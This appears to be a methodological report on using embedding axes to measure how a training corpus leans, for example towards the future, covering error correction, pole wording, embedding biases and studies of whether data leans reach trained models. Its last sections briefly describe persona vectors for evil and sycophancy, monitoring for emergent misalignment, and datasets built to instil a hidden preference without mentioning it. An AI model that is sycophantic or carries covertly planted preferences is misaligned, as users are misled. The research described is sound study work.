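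To correct a share, a researcher needs two error rates. The true positive rate, t, is the proportion of documents about the future that land on the future side. The false positive rate, f, is the proportion of all other documents that land there too. If p is the true share of documents about the future, the observed share q is

q = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

Solving for p gives the adjusted count:

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

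Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. De Dampierre and colleagues observed a future share of 85.8%. With an assumed true positive rate of 95%, the corrected share depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Corrected future share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 80% | 39% |

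At 30%, the two kinds of error happen to cancel. Rates of 60% or 75% are plausible, because an offset of one standard deviation would put 84% of neutral prompts on the future side. The formula is unreliable when t and f are close, because it divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. A negative result means the assumed rates can't be right for that corpus.

### What a labelled sample provides

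Readers can supply both rates by labelling a random sample without seeing the scores. Suppose they label 500 of the 9,333 prompts, with these invented results:

| Readers' label | Future side | Past side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the future | 352 | 18 | 370 |
| Not about the future | 78 | 52 | 130 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The true positive rate is 352 / 370, or 95% (95% interval about 93% to 97%), and the false positive rate is 78 / 130, or 60% (95% interval about 52% to 68%). The false positive rate is based on fewer prompts. With the uncertainty in both rates included, the formula gives a future share of 74%, with an interval from about 66% to 81%.

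For a single corpus, the readers' labels alone give a simpler and more precise estimate than the adjusted count. Readers labelled 370 of 500 random prompts as being about the future, which gives the same 74% with a narrower interval of 70% to 78%.

The axis can still improve this estimate a little. Of the sampled prompts on the future side, 81.9% really concern the future, as do 25.7% of those on the past side. Weighting these figures by the sizes of the two sides in the whole dataset gives

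0.858 × 81.9% + 0.142 × 25.7% = 73.9%.

The margin of error shrinks from 3.8 to 3.4 percentage points, about the same reduction as 120 extra labels would give. A more accurate axis would reduce the margin further.

The adjusted count is more useful when a researcher wants to compare many similar corpora without labelling each one. If a second set of prompts has an observed share of 78%, the same rates give a corrected share of 51%. An 8-point gap between the observed shares then corresponds to a real gap of about 22 points. This works only if prompts about the future and all other prompts each score much the same in the second set as in the first. A different mix of formats can change both rates, so labelling at least a small sample from each new corpus would be sensible.

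Readers' labels are imperfect too. In the study by Mutaf and colleagues, three annotators found collectivism in 205, 73 and 29 of the same 440 records (47%, 17% and 7%). The interval from a random sample accounts for sampling error but not for this kind of disagreement. At least two readers should label the same prompts using written definitions and examples, and researchers should publish how often those readers agree.

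### Documents that belong to neither pole

Readers who label prompts as about the future or the past need at least a third label, "neither", and probably a fourth, "both". A request to fix a spreadsheet formula may concern neither, while a prompt that compares last year's sales with next year's forecast concerns both. If readers have only two labels, they must guess on such prompts, and the error rates will partly measure their guesses.

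The false positive rate combines the prompts about the past with those about neither. This can make it high even for an axis that separates future from past well. Consider an invented corpus with no prompts about both:

| Subject of the prompts | Share of the corpus | Proportion on the future side | Contribution to the future side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 54% | 95% | 51.3% |
| Past | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
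| Neither | 40% | 85% | 34.0% |

The future side of the axis contains about 86% of the prompts. This matches neither the share of all prompts that concern the future (54%) nor the share among prompts that concern either time (90%, or 54 out of 60). Both of these shares describe the corpus correctly, so a researcher should state which one a percentage refers to.

One observed share can't reveal the amounts of future, past and neither, because too many combinations produce the same figure. A researcher can use two cut-offs instead, which divide the scores into a past band, a middle band and a future band. Readers' labels then show how each kind of prompt spreads over the bands. For the future band,

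share in the band = F × f₁ + P × f₂ + N × f₃,

where F, P and N are the true shares of future, past and neither, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the proportions of each kind that fall in the band. The past band gives a second equation, and the three true shares must add up to 1. Together these determine all three, as long as the three kinds of prompt spread over the bands differently enough. If "neither" prompts score almost exactly like prompts about the future, no choice of cut-offs will separate them, and the readers' direct count is the only sound estimate.

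Leaving out doubtful documents makes an axis look more accurate than it is. Mutaf and colleagues treated "uncertain" labels as missing and used the majority of the remaining labels, which excluded at most five records per construct. Doubtful documents could make up a large part of a corpus of prompts, so they should stay in the sample and count in the total.

### Why a language model is a weaker judge

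Labels from a language model, like the Mistral labels that de Dampierre and colleagues used, may share the embedding model's mistakes, because both models have learned from large amounts of similar text. In the sample of 500 prompts, 78 landed on the future side although readers said they were not about the future. Suppose 50 of them concern new technology, and a language model calls those 50 "future" but otherwise agrees with the readers:

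| Source of the labels | True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected future share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 95% | 60% | 74% |
| Language model | 96% | 35% | 84% |

The shared mistake makes the axis look more accurate and moves the corrected share further from the true share. More labels from the same model would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

A model's labels can also depend heavily on its instructions. Mutaf and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to label the court records, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on records with a construct and on records without it. Adding a few examples to the instructions raised Qwen 3.8 27B's score for individualism from 0.51, about the level of chance, to 0.83, but lowered its score for collectivism from 0.74 to 0.63. The researchers needed the experts' labels to tell which instructions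 worked better for each construct.

The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so stronger models with reasoning might agree with experts more often. If a language model matches readers on a few hundred prompts, it could reasonably label thousands more, as long as the correction includes its error rates. Readers still have to label the first few hundred, because whether a prompt is "about the future" depends on what people would understand it to mean.

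## How much of the result comes from the poles and the embedding model?

A labelled sample shows how often an axis puts documents on the wrong side, but not why. Some errors come from the wording of the poles, some from overlap between the axis and other distinctions, and some from the embedding model, which may represent the intended contrast poorly or add associations from its own training. De Dampierre and colleagues used one pair of sentences per axis and one embedding model, so their percentages can't show how much each source contributed.

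### The wording of the poles

Researchers often don't explain how they chose their pole words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found that seven of the papers reused earlier lists. Some lists included words for the group being tested. One list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a corpus links women with domestic work would partly compare words for women with other words for women. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which a corpus may mention more often with one group for reasons unrelated to dislike.

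Different word lists for the same concept can also lead to different conclusions. Antoniak and Mimno trained one set of word embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance books and another on reviews of history and biography. They compared six published lists of words for women with the average embedding of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so some lists showed a large difference between the genres and others showed none. One list contained "woman", "she" and "her". Another contained occupations such as "nanny", "counselor" and "socialite", so its results probably also reflected attitudes to those occupations.

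A pair of lists can also fail to separate its two concepts. Antoniak and Mimno built an axis from each pair, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists were in that ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for female and male relatives scored 0.91 on Wikipedia text. Another pair of female and male lists, with words such as "countrywoman" and "witches" against "countryman" and "wizards", scored only 0.38. Lists of surnames for Black and white Americans scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

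Lists with similar embeddings generally make weak axes. Across many randomly generated pairs of noun lists, the more similar the two lists were, the less well a single direction tended to summarize their differences (correlation −0.67). Opposites are especially prone to this problem. Lucy and colleagues point out that a word's nearest neighbour can even be its antonym.

Words with several senses cause a different error. "This is about the work" could refer to a job, a task or a painting, and "work" can also mean "function". A request that begins "My code doesn't work" may score towards work because of that last sense, even if the user is programming a game for fun. "Leisure" has no matching second sense, so these errors would mostly inflate the 76.8% share for work. "Work" is also far more common than "leisure", and Antoniak and Mimno cite evidence that unequal word frequencies can alter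 a measurement. The poles "this is about someone's job" and "this is about someone's free time" would avoid the ambiguity. Scoring the prompts with both pairs of poles would show how many switch between work and leisure.

Using several phrasings helps only if they point in a similar direction. Suppose that each phrasing gives an axis made up of a direction common to all of them and an irrelevant part of its own, and that the irrelevant parts are unrelated to one another. If the axes have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of c, the average of K axes has this similarity to the common direction:

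√(K c / (1 + (K − 1) c)).

| Average similarity between phrasings | One phrasing | Average of 4 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When different phrasings of the poles give scores that agree poorly, the score from a single phrasing is mostly noise. Feuerstein and colleagues saw this when they built a time axis from presidential speeches. The scores were highly unstable with one pair of speeches and steadier with three or more.

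Boutyline and Johnston (2023), in *Forging Better Axes*, studied a measure of this kind called PairDir, which is higher when the differences within pairs are closer to parallel. The text2map help page *test_anchors* quotes their finding that PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, propose a reliability score that compares the chosen words with a set of unrelated words and also works for concepts with only one pole. Both measures come from research on word embeddings, but PairDir is easy to compute for sentences too because it needs only the differences between poles.

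How a researcher pairs the phrases can also matter. Antoniak and Mimno applied principal component analysis to matched pairs such as "man" and "woman" and found one dominant direction, which disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. For words about social class, shuffled pairs fitted a single direction better than the deliberate ones did. A plain average of the differences avoids this problem because their sum is the same for every pairing, unless the researcher rescales each difference to length 1 first.

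### Entangled axes

Many distinctions are correlated in people's judgments, as Osgood showed with his three factors of evaluation, potency and activity. Hollis and Westbury (2016) found in *The principals of meaning* that a widely used word embedding model also organizes meaning mainly by affective distinctions, such as pleasant versus unpleasant.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used the embedding matrix of Google's Gemma 3 models, which holds one fixed list of numbers for each token, to build 28 axes such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each axis was built from ten pairs of antonyms. The scores of 301 words on these axes correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of Americans. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the scores, compared with about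 11% if the 28 axes were unrelated.

The pattern also appears deeper inside the models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes from the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for unrelated axes. The first component corresponded closely to good and bad, while the second and third matched the human factors less well.

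They also tested whether the overlap affects what the models write. They shifted a word's internal representation along one axis, such as ugly–beautiful, and then asked the model to place the word on another, such as hard–soft. The answers moved on the second axis too, and the shift was larger when the axes had a higher cosine similarity. Much of this overlap matches human judgment, because the similarities between the axes also predicted which scales were correlated in the survey.

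Neither paper tested sentence embeddings, so the overlap between a time axis and approval in a model like UAE-Large-V1 is unknown. An overlap could arise because texts about the future often mention hopes, plans and new products, while texts about the past more often mention things that are over. An axis from past to future could therefore point partly towards approval or activity.

Let c be the cosine similarity between the time axis and an approval axis. A text that scores x higher than average on approval, and is average in every other respect, scores c × x higher on time. If c is 0.3 and x is 0.10, the increase is 0.03. If every prompt in a balanced set had this increase, the offset could put about 73% of them on the future side.

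One way to look for an overlap is to compare the axis with many others. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared axes representing demographic groups with 3,872 pairs of antonyms from WordNet. A gender axis aligns closely with maternal–paternal, as expected, and much less with a pair such as centrifugal–centripetal. If hopeful–hopeless ranked near the top for a time axis, the researcher would know to check whether that axis overlaps with approval.

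It is tempting to subtract the overlap from the axis. For a time axis u and an approval axis g, both of length 1, the corrected axis is

u − (u · g) g,

which is at right angles to approval. But this can also remove part of the meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, a stronger treatment that rescales the embeddings to remove the correlations between their dimensions. It lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Reporting the share with and without the correction is therefore safer than treating the corrected figure as the true one.

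Matched sentences give a more direct check. A researcher can write pleasant and unpleasant sentences about both times, for example about next month's wedding, next month's funeral, last month's wedding and last month's funeral. Suppose their average scores are:

| | Future | Past |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Unpleasant | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Moving from past to future raises the score by 0.08, and moving from unpleasant to pleasant raises it by 0.04. Pleasantness therefore has half as much influence as time, which is enough to put the sentence about last month's wedding on the future side. The same sentences could serve as better poles. Each pole would include both pleasant and unpleasant events, so most of the effect of pleasantness would cancel when one pole is subtracted from the other.

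### What sentence embeddings represent poorly

Even a perfect pair of poles can't recover information that the document embeddings barely contain. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, tested BERT-based embedding models on artificial sentences with controlled structures. The similarity of two sentences depended more on whether they mentioned the same people and things than on whether they had the same verb, long modifiers or adjuncts (optional phrases such as "in the garden"), and who did what to whom had little effect.

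This is a particular problem for a time axis because English usually expresses time through verb forms and adjuncts, as in "I will visit my aunt next week" and "I visited my aunt last week". If nouns dominate the embeddings, these two sentences will have similar embeddings and may score on the same side of the axis. A work–leisure axis should be less affected because nouns such as "invoice" and "beach" express much of that distinction.

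In *Axis-LoRA*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much embeddings change when the date in a text changes. They wrote short personal notes, such as one about meeting Marco at a conference in Boston, and changed one detail at a time, such as replacing the date 2024-06-15 with 2024-09-20, or Boston with Seattle. They measured how far each change moved the embedding in cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, and compared this with the effect of replacing one unrelated word at random.

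| Detail changed | MiniLM-L6-v2 | bge-base-en-v1.5 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.34 times | 1.12 times | 1.04 times |
| Place | 3.12 times | 5.29 times | 8.02 times |
| Person or object | 3.35 times | 5.78 times | 5.23 times |
| Event | 2.55 times | 3.01 times | 5.13 times |

In all three models, a new date moved a note's embedding by only 1.0% to 2.8% of the usual distance between two notes, about as much as a random word did, or less. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in 500 items from existing collections of conversations and other personal records.

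Small movements can still change scores on an axis if they all go in the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, straight-line distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so 2.8% of the usual cosine distance is about 17% of the usual straight-line distance. In bge-base-en-v1.5, this is a movement of about 0.16. If a fifth of that ran along the time axis, the score would change by 0.03. The embeddings do contain some information about dates. When Kim and colleagues searched for a note by its date, the correct one was among the top ten results only 4% to 7% of the time, but this rose to between 15% and 18% after they trained an additional network on the finished embeddings.

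The test was also about which date a note mentioned, a finer distinction than whether something has happened yet. Changing "next week" to "last week" usually changes the verb too. The experiment would be worth repeating with such pairs and the embedding model that de Dampierre and colleagues used.

The success of Feuerstein and colleagues in ordering presidential speeches by date is compatible with these results, because a speech contains thousands of words about the events of its year, which is much more evidence than a single date. The order partly survived when they hid explicit years, events and names, though they call this result preliminary. Their axis can't separate when a speech was written from the period it is about, because the two coincide in the speeches. In a training corpus they often differ. For example, a new article about ancient Rome is about the past, but its modern vocabulary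 could move it towards the future end of an axis that reflects when a text was written.

Embedding models may also represent the future and the past unevenly. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used three embedding models to embed each year from 1525 to 2524 as a short label with no other text. Years in the distant past and in the future formed dense clusters, and future years were notably similar to one another. Li, Yao and colleagues say this is likely because future years have fewer documented events to distinguish them.

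If documents behave similarly, texts about the future will resemble one another, while texts about recent history will be scattered among wars, elections and last week's meetings. One sentence about "the past" may then match some of these subjects well and others hardly at all. Consider an invented corpus that is half future and half past:

| Subject | Mean score | Standard deviation | On the future side |
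|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 0.05 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Past | −0.03 | 0.06 | 31% |

The axis would put 63% of this corpus on the future side, entirely because it identifies texts about the past less reliably than texts about the future. Li and colleagues tested bare years rather than documents, so this error is only a possibility to check. Using several sentences for the past pole, about last week, the last century and antiquity, would cover more of the past.

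Embedding models also differ in how many tokens they accept. Feuerstein and colleagues used one model with a limit of 8,191 tokens and another with a limit of 2,048. A model limited to 512 would cover only the first third of a 1,500-token web page. Two models with different limits can give different results for the same document because they process different amounts of its text. Researchers can prevent this by cutting all documents into passages that fit the smallest limit.

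Length could also shift the scores of texts that fit within the limit, for example because longer texts mention more subjects. No one appears to have measured this effect for a semantic axis. A simple check is to group documents by length and compare their future shares, then have readers label some documents from each group to see whether any difference is real.

### Associations inherited from the embedding model

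An embedding model's scores reflect both the text it was trained on and the text being measured. Antoniak and Mimno avoided this by training new word embeddings on each corpus they studied, because a pretrained model might introduce outside information. However, small changes in a corpus can produce different embeddings. For this reason, their earlier paper, *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, advised against relying on a single embedding model. A pretrained sentence-embedding model gives the same numbers every time, but any slant from its own training is also the same every time.

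*The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search*, a blog post by the GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage, shows such a slant. It compared six pairs of short passages about a chief executive that were identical except that one used male pronouns and the other female. The male version was closer to the word "ceo" in all six pairs, by an average of 0.018 (range 0.010 to 0.023). The post doesn't name the embedding model, and the six pairs are similar to each other and unusually full of pronouns, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

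A semantic axis could magnify a difference of this size. Suppose male pronouns raise a text's similarity to the work pole by 0.018 and leave its similarity to the leisure pole unchanged. On an axis of length 0.28, the score would rise by 0.018 / 0.28 = 0.064. Pronouns would probably affect both similarities to some extent, making the increase smaller.

Swapping the pronouns is one way to separate the embedding model's biases from those in the data, a problem that de Dampierre and colleagues left to further research. A researcher takes the documents about women and men, makes a copy of each with the other gender's pronouns, and scores both versions. Suppose these are the average scores from leisure (negative) to work (positive):

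| Documents | With female pronouns | With male pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Originally about women | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Originally about men | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The original documents differ by 0.05, from −0.02 for women to 0.03 for men. With the same pronouns in both groups, the difference is 0.03, which comes from the rest of the text. The other 0.02 comes from the embedding model's response to the pronouns. In practice, the researcher would also need to swap names and words such as "mother", and discard documents that no longer make sense, such as many about pregnancy.

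Technology is the most likely unwanted association on the time axis, and no equally simple swap can test for it. A researcher could instead write matched requests about old and new technology, such as repairing a typewriter and repairing a laptop, that don't mention time. If the requests about new technology consistently score higher, the embedding model associates new technology with the future. The researcher could then judge from the size of the difference whether this association might explain much of the 85.8%.

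### A test that crosses wordings with models

A sensitivity test should combine every wording of the poles with every embedding model, because varying only one can't reveal a problem with the other. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) ran a related test in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examining how consistent bias scores remained when they changed the random seed for training the embeddings, the scoring formula or the chosen words.

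For the 9,333 prompts, eight pole wordings and five embedding models would be a reasonable size:

1. Write the eight pairs of poles before looking at any results. Include the original sentences, some that avoid the words "future" and "past", and some with pleasant and unpleasant events at both ends.
2. Choose models from different developers, because versions of one model probably have many errors in common. Include the original UAE-Large-V1.
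3. Score the same documents with all 40 combinations, setting the cut-off separately for each one because the offset can differ.
4. Add a few control axes that should have little to do with the prompts, such as "this is about the north" and "this is about the south".
5. Compare the future shares, and also check whether the combinations put the same prompts on the future side.

Several models are necessary because the best one can depend on the text. In the test on presidential speeches, voyage-lite-01 ordered Republican presidents' speeches better than ada-002 did (agreement of 0.87 against 0.72), but ada-002 did better on Democratic presidents' speeches (0.80 against 0.71).

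The test takes little compute because each model embeds each document only once. Five models require 46,665 document embeddings, and the eight wordings add only 80 embeddings of pole sentences.

A smaller version, with four wordings and three models, might give these future shares:

| Poles | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About the future" / "about the past" | 84% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
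| "Will happen" / "has happened" | 66% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| "Next year" / "last year" | 68% | 64% | 63% | 65% |
| Pleasant and unpleasant events, coming or past | 62% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| Average | 70% | 66% | 65% | 67% |

Every combination of wording and model places more prompts on the future side than on the past side, so the direction of the lean doesn't depend on these choices. The size of the lean depends more on the wording than on the model, with averages differing by 22 percentage points between wordings and by only 5 between models. The original sentences give by far the highest shares, perhaps because prompts about technology are embedded close to the word "future". From these results, a researcher could report that between 56% and 84% of prompts lean towards the future, but couldn't justify reporting 84% alone.

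The pattern of disagreement indicates where to look for the cause:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Shares change with the wording but hardly with the model | Some poles include unwanted meanings |
| Shares change with the model but hardly with the wording | The models have different associations, or process different amounts of text |
| One combination stands out | That model represents a particular phrase unusually |
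| Shares are similar throughout, but different prompts are on the future side | The agreement is a coincidence |
| Shares are similar throughout, and mostly the same prompts are on the future side | The lean is robust to wording and model |

Equal shares are weak evidence on their own, because two axes can put the same share of prompts on the future side but disagree about which ones. Their agreement on individual prompts has to exceed the level expected by chance, which is 68% for two unrelated axes that each put 80% of the prompts on the future side. Control axes, such as north–south, test the cut-offs. If 80% of the prompts also fall on the north side and reading them reveals no reason, the cut-offs are probably wrong.

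For a lean to be robust, the variation between combinations should also be small compared with the distance from the chosen reference. If the share of prompts about the future ranged from 76% to 84% across combinations, that would support a claim that more than half of the prompts concern the future. But if 80% of real requests concern the future, the same range wouldn't settle whether the prompts do so more often.

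Even a robust result could come from an error that all the models share. Embedding models from different developers learn from similar web text, so all five could associate laptops with the future. The researcher should therefore include the hand-labelled prompts when scoring, to check which combinations of poles and model agree with readers. If all 40 combinations give about 85% and readers find 74%, the lean is robust to the choice of poles and model, but the estimate of its size is too high.

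## Does a lean in the data appear in the trained model?

Even if readers confirmed that a corpus leans towards the future and several embedding models gave the same result, that would describe only the texts. Most people who measure a corpus want to know about the model trained on it. De Dampierre and colleagues did not train a model on their 9,333 prompts, so evidence about models has to come from elsewhere. There is fairly strong evidence that models pick up stereotyped word associations from their training data, and suggestive evidence that they pick up political views. A semantic axis is meant to measure the amount of text about a subject, and the evidence that this amount affects the model is thin.

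### Four steps from corpus to user

The inference from a corpus to a user's experience has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The corpus leans | A calibrated share, checked against readers and compared with a stated reference |
| The model learns the lean | Different behaviour in models that differ only in the balance of their training data |
| Later training leaves it in place | The same test on one model before and after instruction and preference training |
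| Users meet it in outputs | Answers to the kinds of request that users make |

The second step also requires deciding what behaviour would count as a lean toward the future. The model might bring up the future more often when a prompt leaves the time open, or answer questions about plans better than questions about history. Extra text about the future could plausibly cause either. The model might also describe the future more favourably, but that depends more on the content of the texts than on how many there are.

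### How stereotypes develop during training

The most detailed evidence on the second and third steps comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. The main series follows OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. It includes 92 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter version, 61 of the 7-billion version and 122 of the 13-billion version. They also tested 40 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, which has only pretraining, and two further sets of models with different random seeds or different pretraining data.

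Their tests consist of sentence pairs, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. On CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,677 pairs, the smallest OLMo 2 model had these scores:

| Point in training | Bias score |
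|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| After about 7% of pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After instruction training | 59.1% |
| After preference training | 59.9% |
| Finished chat model | 59.7% |

Almost all of the rise in the total score happened early, while the model was also rapidly getting better at predicting ordinary text. Later training hardly changed the total, but it changed some category scores. Between the start of instruction training and the finished model, the nationality score rose from 53.2% to 57.9% and the race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%. A model with random weights scored 46.1% instead of 50%, so the test itself has an offset.

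To connect these preferences with the data, Yahia and colleagues counted words in samples of each model's pretraining text. They recorded how often two words occurred within 40 words of each other and converted the counts into pointwise mutual information. For the pair about Italy, the measure is

Δ = PMI("Italy", "lazy") − PMI("Italy", "diligent").

A positive Δ means that the corpus links Italy more closely with "lazy". Before training, Δ had no positive rank correlation with the model's preferences across all the pairs, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was reliably positive in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and a second collection, StereoSet. In OLMo 2 it rose steeply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly level, including through later training. The correlation was also positive for most individual types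 of bias in both base models.

In a further experiment on three small models (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), the researchers added noise to the model's representation of a word such as "Italy", which weakened the stereotyped preference. They then restored single activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and measured how much of the preference came back. Activations copied from the base model into the chat model restored about as much of the preference as the chat model's own, and copying in the other direction worked equally well. Later training had therefore left the internal basis of these stereotypes largely intact.

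The evidence above concerns probabilities rather than the answers users read. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and many of its scores were close to zero. But the 1-billion and 7-billion models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after later training. This preference could hide a bias that the sentence pairs detect, so the fourth step remains unresolved for these models.

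### Why an association is not an amount

The correlation provides no evidence about how having more text about one subject affects the trained model. Like the earlier measure for "she" and "he", Δ depends on which words appear together, regardless of how much text each subject has. Doubling the number of documents about Italy, with the same mixture of opinions, would barely change Δ. The adjustment for word frequency removes most of any remaining effect.

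This suited a study of stereotypes, but it means the result can't support a claim about a corpus that is 86% future. Yahia and colleagues mention earlier work on Pythia that looked at how often gendered terms appear in pretraining data. That work is closer to a question about amounts, but it covered only gender.

Their comparison of 25 models with 1 billion parameters and different pretraining data comes closer to testing cause and effect. Scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 52.0% to 59.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The choice of data therefore seems to affect scores somewhat more than the random seed does, although the two sets of models also differ in size.

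StereoSet scores showed no steady trend as one web corpus, DCLM-Baseline, replaced an older corpus, Dolma 1.7, in the training mixture. With DCLM-Baseline at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the mixture, the scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the differences could be noise. Nobody had balanced these mixtures along a chosen axis, and they differed in many ways at once.

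### A small model and 37 novels

Researchers can know exactly what a model learned from if its training corpus is small enough. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës, totalling 7.6 million tokens. They examined the model with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent its activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran 665 short prompts through the model, labelled with eleven concepts such as marriage, wealth and duty, and recorded which features were active for which concepts.

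Across the model's eight layers, 121 features responded mainly to women, 80 to marriage, 74 to men and only one to scandal. In the last layer, features linked marriage strongly with wealth and society but only weakly with love. Mahran and Simbeck cite literary scholarship to argue that this matches the novels, in which marriage is often an economic matter.

The researchers did not count how often the novels discuss each subject, so it is unclear whether the larger number of features for women reflects more text about women. Some links may come from the prompts. The prompt "His wife" has the labels for marriage, women and men, so any feature that responds to "wife" connects all three, whatever the novels contain. A second model trained on different books and tested with the same prompts would show which links depend on the corpus. The study shows that a small model can contain recognizable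 themes from its training data, but not how the amount of text on a theme relates to the model's behaviour.

### Political views in data and answers

Ceron and colleagues, whose counts of left- and right-leaning documents appeared earlier, also compared training data with model answers. They took 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Each statement concerns at least one of eight policy issues, such as expanding social welfare or restricting migration. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. They then averaged the answers to get the model's stance on each issue, from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

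For the training data, a language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy. If S documents support it and O oppose it, the stance of the data is (S − O) / (S + O). The two sets of stances correlated as follows:

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Pretraining text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after instruction training | Instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
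| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Each correlation comes from only eight points, one per issue. A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a model correlates at r₁ with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at r₂ with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

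r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If two of the correlations are 0.92 and 0.96, the third must be at least 0.77, so a model would appear to match a corpus it had never learned from. A more informative test would look only at issues on which the corpora differ, such as economic policy, and check whether the models differ in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't conclude that changing the data would change the model proportionally.

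Olmo 3's stances also kept the same direction throughout its training. But its instruction and preference data leaned the same way as its pretraining text, so the result can't show whether a lean from pretraining would persist if later data leaned the other way. The stance formula also doesn't account for the number of documents, so 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents give the same 0.2 as 60 million and 40 million.

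### Axes built from the model's own activations

A semantic axis normally comes from a separate embedding model, but researchers can apply the same subtraction to the activations of the language model they want to study. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) did this for character traits such as evil and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the procedure to base models:

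1. Prompt the model to show a trait, and separately to show its opposite.
2. Have a second model rate the answers, and keep those that are coherent and fit the prompt.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each set of answers.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector v.

Steering tests whether the direction v affects the language model's behaviour. It adds v to the model's activations while the model generates text, which should strengthen the trait. An axis in a separate embedding model can't be tested this way, because changes to the embedding model don't affect the language model.

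Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in Olmo 3's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. But steering towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after preference training. Later training can therefore weaken a behaviour without removing the direction associated with it, so evidence about a model's internals can't replace testing its answers.

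A persona vector can also screen training data. A researcher runs the prompts and answers through the model before any fine-tuning and averages the activations. The researcher then does the same with the model's own answers to those prompts, and projects the difference onto the vector:

predicted shift = (h_data − h_own) · v / ‖v‖,

where h_data and h_own are the two averages. A positive result means that the answers in the dataset show more of the trait than the model's own, so fine-tuning on them should push the model towards it. Because both sets of answers respond to the same prompts, much of any offset cancels. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses projections in a similar way during fine-tuning, taking the directions from the original model and measuring its position along them at every checkpoint.

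Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that adds the data's average activation to the model instead of projecting it onto a vector. They used datasets designed to create a preference without mentioning it, and asked Qwen3-14B questions such as what its favourite animal was. The table gives the percentage of answers that named each target:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
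|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
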